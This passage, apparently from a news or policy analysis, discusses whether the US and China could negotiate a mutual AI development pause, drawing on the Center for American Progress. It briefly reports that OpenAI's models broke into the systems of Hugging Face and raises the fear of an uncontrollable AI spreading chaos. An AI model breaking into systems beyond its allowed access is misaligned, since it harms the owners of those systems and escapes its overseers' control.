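But the Chinese experts were rejecting an appeal from American companies that came with demands for tighter chip controls. There is no public sign that Washington has offered China a mutual, verified slowdown. The Center for American Progress observes that Bessent's case against pausing assumed that China would not cooperate. Negotiators could test that assumption. Until they do, Bessent's statement that America cannot pause gives Chinese officials a reason not to pause either, which makes the outcome he predicted more likely.

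The Center for American Progress argues that the two countries can hold talks without trusting each other, because each has selfish reasons to prevent a disaster. An uncontrollable AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The party probably believes it can manage its own laboratories and worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model under pressure from investors, so it should want to know what Washington is doing about that risk. The think tank would begin with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, at which Chinese officials could ask questions.

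An American pause could benefit Beijing even if it proved nothing about American intentions, because American laboratories would be less likely to cause an accident that spreads to China. But China would get that benefit without doing anything in return. Chinese leaders would have a self-interested reason to slow their own developers only if they also feared Chinese models.
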